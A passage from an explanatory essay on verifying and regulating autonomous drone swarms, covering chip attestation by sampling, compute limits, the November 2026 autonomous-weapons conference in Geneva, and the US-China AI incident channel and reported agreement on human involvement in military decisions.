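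A hash or a zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware, but neither shows which program the drones run. Remote attestation is meant to show this, but like the meters, it depends on a chip that both sides trust. Neither side would trust a chip made by the other. South could make the chips for its own weapons and let North take apart a random sample. If South had tampered with 10 of 200 chips and North opened 40, the chance of missing all ten would be about 10 per cent. But taking a chip apart reveals how it works, and North would still need to confirm that nothing else in the drone can fire the weapon.

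Fujimoto and Benz suggest research into limits on computing power for military AI, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than behaviour. Such limits could suit the large models that advise commanders. They are poorly suited to swarms, because the prototype collision-avoidance networks described earlier had only 300 units each, and a response rule with a dangerous gain can fit in one line of code.

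### Geneva and the US-China channel in December 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

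Delegates at the conference disagreed over how firmly to commit. Seven countries wanted to negotiate a binding agreement, and NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) names Brazil, Austria and New Zealand among them. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that the group asked for twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat responsible for the text proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

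The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years and may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The decision creates no new restrictions on weapons until states adopt an instrument.

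The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what a large majority wants. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, calls for negotiating an instrument. Supporters of binding rules argue that nobody can reliably predict or limit what these weapons will hit, that the law on protecting civilians requires judgements machines cannot make, and that delay lets the weapons spread before rules are in place. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

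The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Both have argued over the years that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. American officials have preferred voluntary principles and have said that greater accuracy could spare civilians. President Trump objects more broadly to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a class of weapons so narrow that it might exclude most of those now in development.

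Neither camp's main arguments concern a clash between two swarms. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can regulate. That question concerns a single weapon's effects on its victims. Two swarms that shoot only at each other over open sea might raise few objections under this law and still start a war. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to addressing such a clash, if the experts decide that a commander must be able to predict an opponent's reactions. They could do so without a new mandate, but the public accounts of the conference don't mention any plan to.

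The channel between Washington and Beijing is closer in form to what a combined system would need. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but referred to AI. Neither passage, as printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions weapons or defines an incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a November speech in which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving AI.

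Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, doubt that much information will pass through the channel, because no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. A collision between military drones would be different, since each government would know about its own aircraft at once. The obstacles would be whether a government is willing to admit a fault and whether the other side believes the admission. A call through the channel would be more convincing if the caller had already handed over the hash of a flight record.

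A further step followed on 20 November. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that neither should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. At the same summit, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin did put in writing an older principle, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

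Even a written version of Bessent's sentence would not cover the swarms. A person gives the order to send drones on patrol, but it is a routine order that no one would call a major operation. The first automatic shot would come later, from software that the order had already switched on. To cover that case, the two governments would have to say which smaller decisions need a person, or how many shots a machine may fire before a person takes over. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.
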